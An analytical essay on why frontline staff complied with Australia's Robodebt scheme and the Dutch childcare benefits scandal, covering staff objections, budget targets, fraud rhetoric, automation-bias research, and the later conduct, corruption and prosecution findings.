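From early 2017, CPSU members told the union they had serious concerns about the scheme and how DHS was treating its employees. The union issued media releases and open letters and wrote formally to ministers and DHS executives. The Attorney-General's Department reports that the union got little meaningful response. In 2023, Donnelly, the union's national secretary, planned to publish members' own words about Robodebt but found them too distressing to publish.

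The CPSU's campaign started about a year after Taylor's first emails and followed weeks of newspaper stories. It shows that the union knew about many of the problems by then, but it is weaker evidence of what members had noticed on their own. The union's 2017 statements were also more specific than its later ones. In January 2017, its spokesman described how far individual debts shrank when staff reviewed them. When the union said in July 2023 that members had known the scheme was illegal, the Royal Commission had already published the legal history.

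### Types of response

Managers responded to these objections in several ways:

| Response | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No answer on the substance | Campbell's handling of Taylor's email, and the union's letters to executives | Findings of the Royal Commission |
| Reassurance | Campbell's message to staff in January 2017 | The message itself, and testimony about similar assurances |
| Referral back down the line | Taylor wrote to the secretary, and the general manager for customer compliance visited her | Exhibits include a forwarded copy of the email |
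| Threat | Blake was allegedly warned that she could lose her job | Alleged in court, with similar complaints from the union and in anonymous submissions |
| Transfer | Blake was allegedly told that she could ask to move | Alleged in court |

Reassurance is the best-documented response from managers. Bannister reports that employees who raised concerns heard "over and over" that the system was working as intended. This was true in one sense, because its designers had intended it to average people's incomes when they did not reply. It also allowed managers to count corrected debts in the system's favour. If a recipient sent in her payslips and a debt of A$2,600 disappeared, an employee might see proof that the debt had been false, even if a manager called it proof that the safeguards worked. A manager who reasoned this way would not have taken any number of corrected debts as evidence that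 the method was at fault.

Referring Taylor's complaint to Harfield made some practical sense, since a departmental secretary cannot investigate every email and the head of compliance would understand the details. But Harfield was also responsible for the scheme that Taylor was criticising, and a manager from another division, or a lawyer, would have had less reason to defend it.

The evidence of threats is weaker, consisting mainly of Blake's untested claim, anonymous recollections and statements by the union. But managers usually make threats in conversation, so we should expect less written evidence of them than of a message to all staff. The record shows that managers disregarded objections, but not yet whether they often punished the people who raised them.

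The table leaves out partial repairs. In early 2017 the minister, Alan Tudge, had DHS make several changes to the OCI, including adding a manual step before it calculated a debt by averaging. Holmes accepted that he partly wanted to make the system work better, but concluded that he also wanted to repair its public image and was not open to significant changes to its fundamental features.

An invented case shows the difference between these repairs and what Taylor was asking for. A man earns A$600 every fortnight at a café while on benefit, and reports it under the café's name. The tax data lists the same wages under the name of the company that owns the café. The OCI sometimes failed to match such names and counted the earnings twice, as the report extract in Tasmanian Times explains. It would then have credited him with A$1,200. With the same illustrative free area of A$100 and taper of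 50 cents as before, the false overpayment is

(1,200 − 100) × 0.50 − (600 − 100) × 0.50 = A$300 a fortnight.

If a man with steady pay has a debt caused by faulty name matching, a manager could remove the whole debt by fixing the matching, because averaging does him no harm. The same fix would not help a woman who worked for half the year and claimed benefit for the other half, because her false debt comes from averaging. DHS could therefore respond to real complaints from its staff and improve the system while continuing to raise false debts.

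### What staff meant when they said it was wrong

The claim that staff "knew" could mean they knew that particular debts were inaccurate, that the method was unfair, or that the whole practice was illegal. There is strong evidence that they knew particular debts were inaccurate. Taylor, Blake and the January 2017 whistleblower all described ways the process produced wrong debts, and officers who reassessed disputed cases could see the sums fall. Holmes accepted Taylor's points without reservation.

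There is also good evidence that some staff thought the scheme was unfair. Taylor's reference to stealing was a moral accusation as well as a complaint about arithmetic. Blake said she had questioned both the ethics and the validity of the scheme. Both objected that DHS was taking money from people who did not owe it.

There is much less evidence that frontline staff called the scheme unlawful at the time. Taylor's accusation of stealing comes close, but the quoted parts of her emails don't address what the Social Security Act required. Staff also had reason to think averaging was legal, because they had used it in limited circumstances before Robodebt. Holmes considered that earlier use legitimate, and an officer who remembered it might have thought DHS was using a lawful method carelessly. The tribunal decisions that rejected averaging were little help to staff, because first-instance decisions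 were not routinely published. Holmes recommended changing this.

The clearest doubts raised at the time about whether the scheme was lawful came from officials who did not handle cases. Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at the Department of Social Services, had been worried since early 2017 that averaging was unlawful. She grew more worried in April 2018, when she learned of an article by Terry Carney, a law professor who had ruled against Robodebt debts as a tribunal member. She asked for permission to seek outside legal advice, and her department refused.

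That July Lumley's branch manager did order legal advice, and the law firm Clayton Utz delivered a draft on 14 August. Lumley kept pressing for action on it. In September she prompted a colleague to raise it. Probably in November, she gave her branch manager a folder containing all the legal advice and a chronology, and on 11 December she sent another email. The department paid the firm's invoice but never had the advice finalised, and DHS went on raising debts for almost another year.

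Lumley had expertise, access to legal advice and a precise legal question, but she still could not stop the scheme. This suggests that frontline staff might also have failed if they had raised legal objections. But managers would have found it harder to answer a legal objection by promising better letters or a new manual check, because if the method was unlawful, DHS had to stop using it however well the website worked.

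The distinction between inaccuracy and illegality also matters less than managers made it seem. Under the Act, a debt that did not match a person's actual fortnightly earnings had no legal basis. When Taylor reported that the process could not establish what people had earned, she identified the fact on which the legal argument depended, even if she never mentioned the statute. DHS's legal division could have drawn the legal conclusion from her report.

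### How many objected

Nobody knows how many employees complained. Those known to have done so include Taylor, Blake, Baker and a few others who can be named, as well as staff who made anonymous submissions and members who contacted the union. The Royal Commission received 1,099 submissions, but recipients and organisations also made them, so the total is not a count of staff. Donnelly's estimate of how many employees left because of Robodebt would not help much even if correct, because people can leave without telling anyone why.

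The surviving accounts could overstate or understate how common objections were among staff. Employees with a grievance had more reason to write to the Commission than those who found the work acceptable. But some who objected may have stayed silent because they still worked for Services Australia and feared for their jobs. Others may have complained once to a team leader in 2016, received a reassuring answer and forgotten about it.

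The Compliance Help Desk's correspondence from 2016 would give a better idea of how many officers raised the problem. If dozens in different offices had asked about the same kind of false debt, managers could not reasonably have treated Taylor as an isolated critic. If she was almost alone, the union's claim that "we all tried to tell them" is an exaggeration. Even then, the fault was not especially hard to find, since Taylor and Blake each described it from ordinary casework, without the legal advice or pilot results that senior officials had.

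### Recommendations 13.1 to 13.4

Holmes found that DHS had not consulted frontline employees before introducing the scheme. She made four recommendations on the basis of their evidence, listed by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme:

- **13.1:** Services Australia should consult frontline staff in a "genuine and receptive" way when it designs and introduces new programs.
- **13.2:** Frontline staff should have better ways of giving feedback, in an open environment, and management should review what they report and respond to it.
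- **13.3:** Vulnerable recipients should have more opportunities to get help face to face.
- **13.4:** Services Australia should provide more social workers for both recipients and staff, with better referral processes.

Consultation might well have helped in early 2015. DHS guidelines already warned officers about the flaw in averaging, so an experienced officer could have raised the problem at the first meeting. Better feedback channels would have made less difference by themselves. Taylor used the help desk, three levels of management and the secretary's email address, and all of her messages could have reached someone with the power to act, but no manager would decide whether she was right. The duty to respond is therefore the most useful part of recommendation 13.2, although a manager could meet it by sending a reassuring email.

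According to Services Australia, the government accepted, or accepted in principle, all 56 numbered recommendations on 13 November 2023. That count excludes the 57th, an unnumbered proposal about access to cabinet documents. More face-to-face help also requires more employees, but shortly before Holmes reported, Donnelly complained that the latest budget had reduced staffing at Services Australia again.

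None of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations deals specifically with protecting public servants who object to a program or testify about it. The Commonwealth told the Commission that Services Australia had already improved its culture since Robodebt ended, through leadership sessions, internal complaint procedures and training on how to escalate problems. Holmes thought these changes might help prevent a repetition. Blake's allegations of reprisal date from the first half of 2023, when the improvements were supposedly in place. Kieran Pender of the Human Rights Law Centre, which represents her, wants the government to strengthen whistleblower protections, including for people who give evidence to royal commissions.

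## Why most staff kept applying the rules

Colleen Taylor and Jeannie-Marie Blake objected to Robodebt, but most of their colleagues left no record of objecting. We have to infer their reasons for continuing from the targets they worked to, what their superiors told them and the testimony of a few people. They may have felt under pressure, believed that many claimants were cheating, thought that following the rules was the right thing to do, or trusted the system's output more than their own judgement.

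### Counting debts

The compliance officer known as Craig Simpson gave the fullest account of working to a target. He testified on 3 March 2023 about his months in the job in 2015. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Day 41* (2023) lists his signed statement and a record of his employment among that day's exhibits.

According to *Robodebt royal commission*, a news report on the hearing, a spreadsheet in Simpson's office ranked officers by the number of calls they made and debts they raised. Managers never told the officers what their targets were, only whether they were meeting them. Simpson called it "a total obsession with getting numbers".

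Suppose two officers have ten files each. The first checks payslips with every recipient, finds that seven owe nothing, and raises three debts. The second accepts the averaged figures and raises seven debts, the same proportion as in the 2015 pilot. On a spreadsheet like Simpson's, the second officer looks more than twice as productive, although four of her debts may be false. She probably also finishes sooner and can start on more files.

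Such a count rewards an officer for finding an error but not for establishing that there was none. Even an honest officer with an hour to spare therefore has more reason to open a new file than to recheck the last one.

Simpson and several colleagues noticed early on that the calculations rested on invalid assumptions. Managers told them that they were not responsible for the policy and their job was to carry it out. In Riotact, an anonymous former service centre employee recalled a similar response. Staff there had criticised averaging at meetings "from day one", and managers had strongly warned them not to raise it again. Staff who wanted to take the matter higher were threatened.

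Simpson left after about six months because the work conflicted with his values. Colleagues who stayed may have minded the ranking less, and other offices may not have ranked staff. His account also covers a period before the scheme was automated. If DHS kept the spreadsheets, they would show how widely managers ranked staff this way.

### The savings depended on people who did not reply

The pressure for numbers came from the budget. The New Daily's *Top staff ‘resistant’ to Robodebt overhaul* reports that early proposals put the potential savings at A$1.2 billion. Karen Harfield, the general manager for customer compliance, testified that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the budget targets required more interventions.

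A rough calculation shows how far the savings depended on people who never answered DHS's letters. In the 2015 pilot, about 70 per cent of cases ended in a debt, and the average debt was A$2,546, which comes to A$1,782 per case. Only 40 per cent of people got in touch. If DHS had raised debts against those people alone, and their cases had yielded the same amount on average, the 866,857 possible overpayments in the plan would have brought in

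866,857 × 0.40 × A$1,782 ≈ A$618 million,

or about half of the A$1.2 billion. DHS could have investigated the other cases through employers, as it used to, but that would have required far more staff.

Mark Withnell, the general manager who helped draft the proposal, conceded to the National Anti-Corruption Commission that all the costings had assumed automatic averaging for people who did not respond. He also agreed that administrative costs would rise considerably without it. A compliance officer who insisted on real pay records was therefore asking for something the budget did not cover, whether or not she knew it.

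### The Dutch business case

The Dutch benefits department had a similar but smaller target. Every year until 2019, it had to recoup the €25 million for extra checks by cutting incorrect benefits. According to the Dutch House of Representatives, a ministerial committee chaired by Mark Rutte confirmed in 2013 that all new anti-fraud measures should rest on business cases of this kind.

The all-or-nothing approach made such a target much easier to reach. Take the parent from the earlier example, who received €9,000 and left €500 of her own contribution unpaid. If the whole sum that the department reclaimed counted towards the €25 million, it would need about 2,800 parents like her each year. With proportionate recovery, it would need 50,000:

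€25,000,000 ÷ €9,000 ≈ 2,800

€25,000,000 ÷ €500 = 50,000.

The time an official spent reading a parent's papers added nothing to the target if the papers were in order. If the department counted its results after objections, a successful objection would have reduced the total. In late 2018, work for the business case took staff away from handling objections.

Other parts of the state also sought savings. The 2010 Dutch coalition agreement had already imposed large cuts on the tax administration, to be achieved mostly through greater efficiency.

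Politicians heard mainly about the money recovered, which gave them little reason to ask how many of the parents were innocent. State secretary Frans Weekers testified that he knew of the business case but not how the department planned to fulfil it. His successor, Eric Wiebes, received statistics on the CAF team's results in 2015 and 2016 but no description of its methods.

All this evidence is about the organisation. No Dutch case worker has described a ranking like the one in Simpson's office, though the 2020 committee could not look for one. Directors may have passed the target down to individual staff, or met it by choosing which files to check and leaving staff to apply the usual rules.

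### Malisa Golightly's demands

In Australia, several managers described pressure from the late Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary responsible for Robodebt. In its 2026 observations, the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that she had put "unreasonable pressure" on her staff to deliver the scheme within unrealistic time limits and early cost predictions. She did this despite concerns that called for independent legal advice and more work on the proposal.

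The Commission's main example is Withnell, who misled the Department of Social Services in February 2015 about whether the scheme would use averaging. He ran a division of more than 3,000 people that was still delivering half a dozen earlier budget measures. He described relentless pressure, micromanagement and constant interference from Golightly, and said he was already tired before work on Robodebt began. The Commission thought the most likely explanation for his deceit was that her demands had worn him down until he preferred "a quieter life" to insisting on integrity.

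Withnell is a poor witness. The Commission found that he had lied to it about what he expected the scheme to do, and he had an obvious interest in blaming a superior who had died. But two colleagues described her similarly.

Harfield told the Royal Commission that she had suggested a "major response" to the scheme's problems and that Golightly had reacted angrily. She said she could never move Golightly away from the instruction to "deliver the numbers". Harfield's proposals were also limited, because at the time she was trying harder to get recipients to respond online than to change what happened to those who did not.

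Tenille Collins went further. By December 2016 she had misgivings about the scheme, and the press was reporting many complaints. She switched off automatic debt-raising for people who had not replied. When Golightly found out, Collins testified, she "screamed at me irrationally" for about an hour. Golightly had also told her several times that she was not a very good public servant and had threatened her with losing her job. Collins believed that averaging resumed some months later, which fits DHS's wider suspension of the practice from February to August 2017.

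Her testimony is unusually informative because, unlike most staff, she stopped the averaging. It shows that stopping it was technically possible, that the person who did so could expect to suffer for it, and that a manager under severe pressure could still act, at least while newspapers were attacking the scheme.

Harfield, Withnell and Collins all worked well above the compliance officers. A deputy secretary's demands for numbers from general managers may have led team leaders to demand debts from their staff, but the testimony covers the levels between general managers and team leaders less well. Golightly's conduct alone cannot explain the pressure in Simpson's office, because a team leader with a monthly target might have kept the same spreadsheet under a kinder deputy secretary.

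After a later investigation into breaches of the code of conduct, the Australian Public Service Commission found that intimidating senior leaders had created a culture at DHS that discouraged critical discussion, SBS reports. It also found that people often saw criticism as delaying the government's policy. Employees in such a workplace can learn to keep quiet even if no one threatens them personally.

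### What Dutch staff heard about fraud

For years, Dutch officials heard from politicians and their own directors that fraud was everywhere. Some may therefore have applied the rules because they thought it was right, rather than because they were pressured to do something they thought was wrong.

The Bulgarian fraud of 2013 involved housing and healthcare benefits, not childcare, and was possible partly because the department paid first and checked later. Weekers addressed the department's employees afterwards, accompanied by Peter Veld, the head of the tax administration, and Gerard Blankestijn, the head of the benefits department. The three men made it clear that they had had enough and wanted staff to tackle fraud even more vigorously. Weekers also wrote to parliament that the new measures could affect law-abiding citizens, for instance by making them wait longer for their money.

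The speech could have convinced an employee in the audience that many more applicants were dishonest than she had thought. It could also have left her opinion unchanged but shown her that the three most important people in her working life wanted results. Either would have led her to check files more strictly, so the speech supports both belief and pressure as explanations for why staff applied the rules.

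The cabinet's written message later became milder. In the autumn of 2013, the ministerial anti-fraud committee revised a letter to parliament to distinguish deliberate fraud from unintentional errors and to say that the authorities should start from trust. By then the department's hard approach was in full operation, and the 2020 inquiry concluded that the committee had virtually no influence over it. The letter was addressed to parliament rather than to employees, who had heard the earlier call for toughness in person.

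In its weekly reports, the CAF team expressed disbelief in parents' good faith, which suggests that at least some officials had come to share the suspicion. Someone who starts by assuming that 80 per cent of these parents are in the wrong will read a missing timesheet as a sign of fraud, and each parent who fails to produce one will seem to confirm the figure.

This attitude came partly from politicians and the press. The 2024 inquiry by the House of Representatives concluded that MPs and journalists had helped make fraud policy harsher, with one-dimensional stories that did not do justice to reality. The 2020 committee also described overzealous politicians and a tendency to see fraud in every error. These findings do not show how many case workers agreed with what they heard.

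Australian ministers had spoken about welfare in much the same way for years. Catherine Holmes wrote in the preface to her report, reproduced by Tasmanian Times, that the evidence showed that welfare fraud was minuscule, but that nobody would have got that impression from the responsible ministers. She called this rhetoric "easy populism" and said both sides of politics used it.

Yet belief in widespread fraud probably mattered less in Australia, because officers could average someone's income without forming any opinion of that person. Simpson testified that staff were expected to treat people the same way whether they had deceived Centrelink or made an honest mistake, and he had seen almost no dishonesty himself. Dutch officials had to form, or at least record, an opinion of a parent when deciding whether the parent had acted with malice or gross negligence.

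### Doing the job properly

Officials can also believe in the rules without thinking badly of claimants. AAP reports that public servants in the code-of-conduct investigation said they had behaved ethically because they had followed the rules. The Public Service Commission replied that they should also have considered whether Robodebt was a "sound and fair" policy. Those investigated included two former heads of DHS, so they are not a sample of frontline staff, but Simpson's managers also taught a version of the principle that following the rules is ethical.

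That principle is defensible. Voters can remove ministers but not compliance officers, and an official who sets aside rules she dislikes may treat people arbitrarily. The Dutch student grants official who refused a student money because the student owned a car was also using his own judgement. If every employee in a welfare service followed their conscience, the service would be unfair in a different way.

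This argument does not apply to Robodebt, however. Macdonald reports that Taylor wrote in early 2016 that officers had to "ignore evidence that no debt exists", which she called a fraudulent act. Parliament had made benefits depend on what people really earned, so reporting that a debt does not exist is part of administering the law. Taylor was not asking DHS for a more generous policy, and a manager who answered that policy was none of her business had either misunderstood her complaint or chosen to ignore it.

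### Courts and assurances as cover

Dutch officials had a better reason to think they were acting lawfully, because the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, agreed with them. It upheld full recovery in the De Appelbloesem case in late 2012. From then until October 2019, reclaiming a whole year's benefit was safer for a case worker than reclaiming only the €500 shortfall. If she reclaimed only the shortfall, she would have had to explain why she was ignoring the court's case law, and might have expected an auditor to object.

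The department had sought this protection itself, and officials could then present its hard line as required by the courts. The 2020 committee concluded that the judges had helped perpetuate a ruthless application of the law that went beyond what the law prescribed. The committee had also heard years of inaction explained partly on the grounds that the practices were "upheld by the courts", but it accepted none of the explanations it heard as an excuse.

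Legal cover only partly explains frontline behaviour. The all-or-nothing approach started in 2009, so the later rulings can explain why it lasted but not why it began. Officials also withheld reminders, stopped a whole group's benefits before looking at any individual family, and labelled parents as having acted with malice or gross negligence without recording why. The rulings on full recovery did not require any of this.

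Australian staff had no comparable ruling, but they did have assurances from within the government, such as Kathryn Campbell's message in January 2017 that DHS had not changed how it assessed income. From April 2017 they could also read the Ombudsman's favourable report. These assurances came at least a year and a half after officers had begun averaging incomes by hand, so they cannot explain why staff first complied. They may have made it harder for staff to start objecting later.

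Hardly anyone in the compliance area seems to have thought about the law in the early years. Collins testified that she had worried about the speed of the work and what it might overlook, but had not considered whether the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission attributed "profound ignorance of social security law" to the branch that developed Robodebt, and criticised it for not properly involving DHS's own lawyers. It was reasonable for a compliance officer to assume that head office had checked the law, but that assumption was wrong.

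### Trusting the system's output

Automation bias means trusting a machine's output too much. People with this bias follow the output even when other evidence contradicts it, or miss a problem because the machine has not flagged it. Selective adherence means following a machine's advice when it fits a prejudice and discounting it when it does not.

The Dutch risk model might select two applications with the same missing timesheet, one from a Dutch parent and one from a Ghanaian parent. An official with automation bias would treat both as probably wrong because the model selected them. An official who adheres to the model selectively would call the Dutch parent to clear up what he assumes is a mistake, but would treat the Ghanaian parent's missing timesheet as proof that the model was right.

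In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested both biases in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a hypothetical personnel decision about school teachers after receiving a prediction and other information that could serve as a warning against relying on it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert, to see whether people deferred more to the algorithm.

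| Experiment | Participants | Extra deference to the algorithm | Selective adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 605 | Not found | Not tested |
| Second | 904 | Not found | Found, with no significant difference between algorithm and human expert |
| Third | 1,345 civil servants | Not found | Not found |

In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group. They did so whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person, which suggests that prejudice mattered more than the technology.

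The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had broken shortly before, had made officials more aware of discrimination and biased algorithms. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for, or civil servants may have been less prone to the bias all along. Because the participants had just seen the scandal unfold, their responses are limited evidence of how officials behaved in 2014.

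The null results on automation bias give no sign that people deferred to an algorithm more than to a human expert. Participants could still have followed both too readily, so the results don't show that people resisted the algorithm. A small effect also remains possible. If 1,345 people are split evenly into two groups and make a yes-or-no choice, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about five percentage points in each direction.

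In *"Just like I thought"* (2023), Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust. Their behaviour resembles selective adherence, although they were favouring their own view of a situation and not necessarily a prejudice about a group.

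*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, involved about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests before fairness. They were not welfare officials, but their answers suggest that an organisation influences how its staff use a machine's advice.

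None of these experiments included the pressures Simpson and Collins described. Participants had no ranking on the wall, no superior who might shout at them and no court ruling that approved the harsher choice. The experiments can show how people treat advice when they are fairly free to reject it, but staff in both scandals often lacked that freedom.

Evidence from the scandals is thin. InDaily's *Centrelink staffer and client last two witnesses at robodebt royal commission* (2023) reports that the review officer Luke Baker compared the basis for the debts to "the emperor's new clothes" and said staff had not been trained to review the averaging system's decisions. An officer who distrusts the system, as Baker did, may still let a debt stand because they cannot trace how it arose.

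### Which motive counted most

For Robodebt, the best-supported explanation is pressure. Simpson described it from a junior position and Collins and Harfield from more senior ones, and the budget figures show a reason for it without relying on anyone's memory. Trust in the software is the weakest explanation, because officers raised averaged debts by hand for a year before the software did. They may have trusted the tax data, which came from another government agency, but that is different from deferring to an algorithm. The idea that policy was not their responsibility probably made staff more likely to comply, since it gave those under pressure a respectable reason to give in.

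The Dutch evidence is less certain and more evenly balanced between explanations. The business case shows financial pressure on the department, the CAF reports show suspicion among some officials, and the Council of State gave everyone legal cover for the largest repayments. The malice or gross negligence label helps slightly in separating these explanations. It changed how a parent had to repay but not how much she owed, so a target for reducing incorrect benefits gave officials little direct reason to apply it. The rulings on full recovery did not require it either. Its frequent use therefore suggests suspicion, or an effort to clear a backlog, as the memo of February 2016 proposed.

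Researchers could use payment and debt records to test whether targets affected staff decisions. If officials were working towards an annual sum, the share of files ending in a reduction should have risen as the deadline approached, especially in years when the department was behind. In Australia, officers ranked near the bottom should have raised more debts in the following weeks, even if their files were no worse. Neither pattern would be likely if staff were acting only on their opinion of claimants.

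If officials were strict because they thought parents dishonest, they should have been strict about a blurred signature even after the year's savings were secure, when strictness no longer helped anyone meet a target. They should also have been stricter with some groups than with others. If they were merely following the courts, they should have become milder about repayments as soon as the Council of State changed its position in October 2019, but they would have had no new reason to change how they read a parent's papers. That comparison would be difficult to make because of the political scandal of those months, since everybody in the department knew by then that the newspapers were watching.

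Researchers could test whether the system's authority had its own effect by comparing Centrelink's reviews of debts raised by the software with its reviews of similar debts that an officer had calculated by hand. If reviewers upheld more of the software's debts when recipients' payslips were equally good, automation bias would be a reasonable explanation. A new experiment could add the missing pressure by giving officials the same files and advice, but paying some for each error they found and others for each correct decision.

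## Who was held responsible

Australian investigators have found individual public servants at fault over Robodebt, all senior to the staff who handled cases. Dutch prosecutors and judges attributed the conduct behind the childcare benefits scandal to the state and put no official on trial. Neither country's authorities have decided how to divide blame between the staff who applied the rules and those who designed and defended them.

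### Sixteen conduct inquiries

Catherine Holmes sealed the chapter of her 2023 Robodebt report in which she referred people for further investigation, and it stayed secret until March 2026. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that she sent cases to the federal police, the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a legal professional body, heads of departments and the public service commission.

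The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reports that, in the public service cases, Holmes had referred only current employees, because nobody can discipline a public servant who has left. For the sake of equal treatment, department heads and the minister for the public service added former employees and former department heads, which brought the total to 16. Some of the former heads objected that the law did not clearly allow an inquiry into their conduct, and parliament amended it in August 2024.

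The commission published the results that September. Twelve of the 16 had breached the public service's code of conduct, 97 times between them. It named only Kathryn Campbell and her successor as head of DHS, Renée Leon.

Most of Campbell's 12 breaches were failures to act in 2017. She did not ensure that DHS sought legal advice on the scheme, respond adequately to critics and whistleblowers, or fully inform her minister of the legal criticism. She also allowed a culture that kept problems from being properly considered, and restarted averaging that August when she knew, or ought to have known, that the debts might be wrong. The reviewer did not uphold an allegation that she had misled cabinet.

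Leon's 13 breaches date from 2019. She told the Ombudsman that the department's legal position on averaging was "not uncertain", and did not correct this after receiving further advice. She was slow to consult the Solicitor-General, pass on his opinion and stop the averaging. In a statement quoted by AAP, Leon said she stood by what she had done to get definitive legal advice and end the program.

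The number of breaches is a poor guide to how serious each person's conduct was, because one act can breach several parts of the code. Campbell's 12 breaches came from six findings. Leon's 13 came from four, and three of them were breaches of the duty to be honest, which none of Campbell's were. One of the ten people the commission did not name had the highest total, 19.

All ten were current or former staff at Executive Level or Senior Executive Level, grades above ordinary case staff. In a statement published with the results, the Australian Public Service Commission said their conduct included misleading ministers or senior officials, telling staff not to consult people with a direct interest in the matter, and staying silent despite a reasonable concern that the policy was unlawful. The commissioner, Gordon de Brouwer, withheld their names partly to keep people whose conduct would not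 have justified dismissal from losing their current jobs.

Only four people, all current employees, were penalised, with sanctions ranging from reprimands and fines to demotion. Former employees only have to disclose the finding, when asked, if they seek public service work within five years. The taskforce said dismissal might well have been the appropriate penalty for several of them, so a manager who had already retired lost less than a colleague who had done something milder and kept working.

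### Maladministration and corruption

The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first decided not to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it, including Campbell. In April 2025 it opened an inquiry, which heard from more than 40 witnesses and covered only particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018. In March 2026 it found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four.

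Under the 2022 law that created the National Anti-Corruption Commission, conduct is corrupt if it could harm the "honest or impartial" exercise of an official's powers, or if it breaches public trust. The commission relied on a High Court judgment about a similar state law, which held that such wording covers only an official's honesty, not how well the official does the job. An official can therefore do enormous damage through negligence without being corrupt. Lying in the course of official duties can be corrupt even if nobody believes the lie.

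Suppose two managers receive advice that averaging is unlawful. One leaves it unread and lets the scheme go ahead. The other reads it, then falsely assures a colleague that the department has dropped averaging. Welfare recipients get the same false debts either way, but only the second manager is corrupt. The first is guilty of maladministration, which may justify discipline or compensation but not a corruption finding.

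The commission agreed with many of Holmes's criticisms of how the departments had run the scheme. It differed from her mainly about what particular people had known or intended:

| Person | Royal Commission, 2023 | Anti-corruption commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | Deliberately misled a cabinet committee | Deliberately misled the Department of Social Services, but perhaps not the cabinet committee |
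| Serena Wilson | Misled the Ombudsman at a first meeting and in later replies | Misled the Ombudsman, but not at the first meeting |
| Catherine Halbert, a senior social services official | Knowingly acted in a way that was meant to mislead the Ombudsman or did so | Not corrupt |
| Scott Morrison, then minister for social services | Allowed cabinet to be misled | Not corrupt, because he relied on his department |

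It also cleared Campbell and the DHS lawyer Annette Musolino.

Withnell told two social services officials on 27 February 2015 that a revised proposal would not use income averaging, then had a subordinate make cosmetic changes to the text. The commission had no doubt that he meant to deceive the officials. But two of his colleagues believed that averaging the incomes of people who did not reply was an existing last-resort practice on a larger scale, and needed no new law. Withnell might have come to share that view by the time the proposal reached cabinet. If so, he lied about the method but did not believe he was hiding anything illegal from ministers.

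Wilson's case depended on a change to her department's reply to the Ombudsman's office, made within a few hours in February 2017. The office had asked for any legal advice the department held on averaging. That morning's draft mentioned both the unfavourable advice of 2014 and newer, favourable advice, but the reply sent that afternoon included only the newer advice. Wilson eventually conceded that she had probably made the change. The commission was more lenient about her silence at a January meeting, because it was held only to plan the investigation and the Ombudsman's staff had not yet asked for legal advice.

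Morrison was dealing with 51 budget proposals from his portfolio, and the cabinet committee sat for four to six hours at a time over several weeks. The paperwork did not say that Robodebt required legislation. The commission accepted that a minister in his position had to trust what the departments had certified.

It referred neither Withnell nor Wilson to prosecutors. It had made its findings on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the two's admissions to it were inadmissible there. Neither could be demoted, because both had retired. Centrelink had taken A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse. A story by the news agency AAP in Canberra Daily quoted her as calling the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

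### Dutch ministers and a promise to three officials

In the Netherlands, the most visible penalties were political. Menno Snel, the state secretary for finance, resigned in December 2019. Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, a month after "Unprecedented injustice" appeared, but Rutte stayed on as caretaker and led the next cabinet.

DutchNews.nl's *Civil servants ‘promised immunity from disciplinary action’ over childcare scandal* (2020) recounts a report by the broadcaster RTL Nieuws that three senior employees in the department that handled suspected benefit fraud sought guarantees to protect themselves before cooperating with an inquiry by internal auditors. Jaap Uijlenbroek, then head of the tax administration, agreed. In his draft memo, he stated that no individual had committed "culpable actions" and promised to keep whatever the three disclosed out of their personnel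 files.

The finance ministry's most senior official returned the memo with a note saying that crimes could not be ruled out in advance. RTL's report appeared in May 2020, but Uijlenbroek had left in January, so the exchange must have happened earlier. It is unclear whether the promise ever took effect.

Such a promise has a reasonable case behind it, because auditors who need to know how a practice arose may learn more from people who do not fear for their jobs. But Uijlenbroek declared the three employees blameless before the auditors had finished, which went beyond protecting what the employees said.

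### The prosecutors' decision

On 19 May 2020, Snel's successors asked prosecutors to consider whether officials had committed extortion or discrimination between 2013 and 2017. The chief prosecutor in The Hague found no suspicion of a crime in a 20-page letter dated 7 January 2021, the Openbaar Ministerie's *Beslissing op uw aangifte van 19 mei 2020* (2021).

Extortion by an official (*knevelarij*) means demanding money for the public purse while knowing that the person does not owe it. The offence could cover reclaiming a benefit but not stopping one, because a stopped benefit was money due to the parent, not the state. Until October 2019, however, the Council of State had held that parents owed the whole sum being reclaimed, so officials who followed its case law could hardly have known otherwise.

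The prosecutors also considered coercion, which requires officials to exceed their powers on purpose. In March 2017 the Council of State had ruled that the "soft stop" used against groups of parents did not comply with the law. The department had chosen the soft stop partly because its computer system could end payments but not suspend them. The prosecutors thought officials had sincerely believed the practice was allowed. They noted that in 2010 the National Ombudsman had found nothing improper in the suspension of payments to more than 1,700 parents.

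They examined three searches of benefit applicants by nationality and accepted that these amounted to indirect distinction by race. But they concluded that a search alone did not take away anyone's rights, and they saw no sign that officials had then judged foreign parents more strictly. After the Bulgarian search, the department selected 246 of the 363 people by unknown criteria, wrote to them and stopped 77 benefits. The papers on the Ghanaian search showed no such follow-up, although Amnesty International had described that search as an investigation of all 6,047 applicants.

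The conclusion that foreign parents were not judged more strictly rests on incomplete evidence. The prosecutors wrote that they did not have the thousands of individual files, so they did not know how all the officials involved had acted. They saw no reason to ask for the files. Stricter judgement would show up mainly in those files, where decisions about similar paperwork from parents of different nationalities could be compared.

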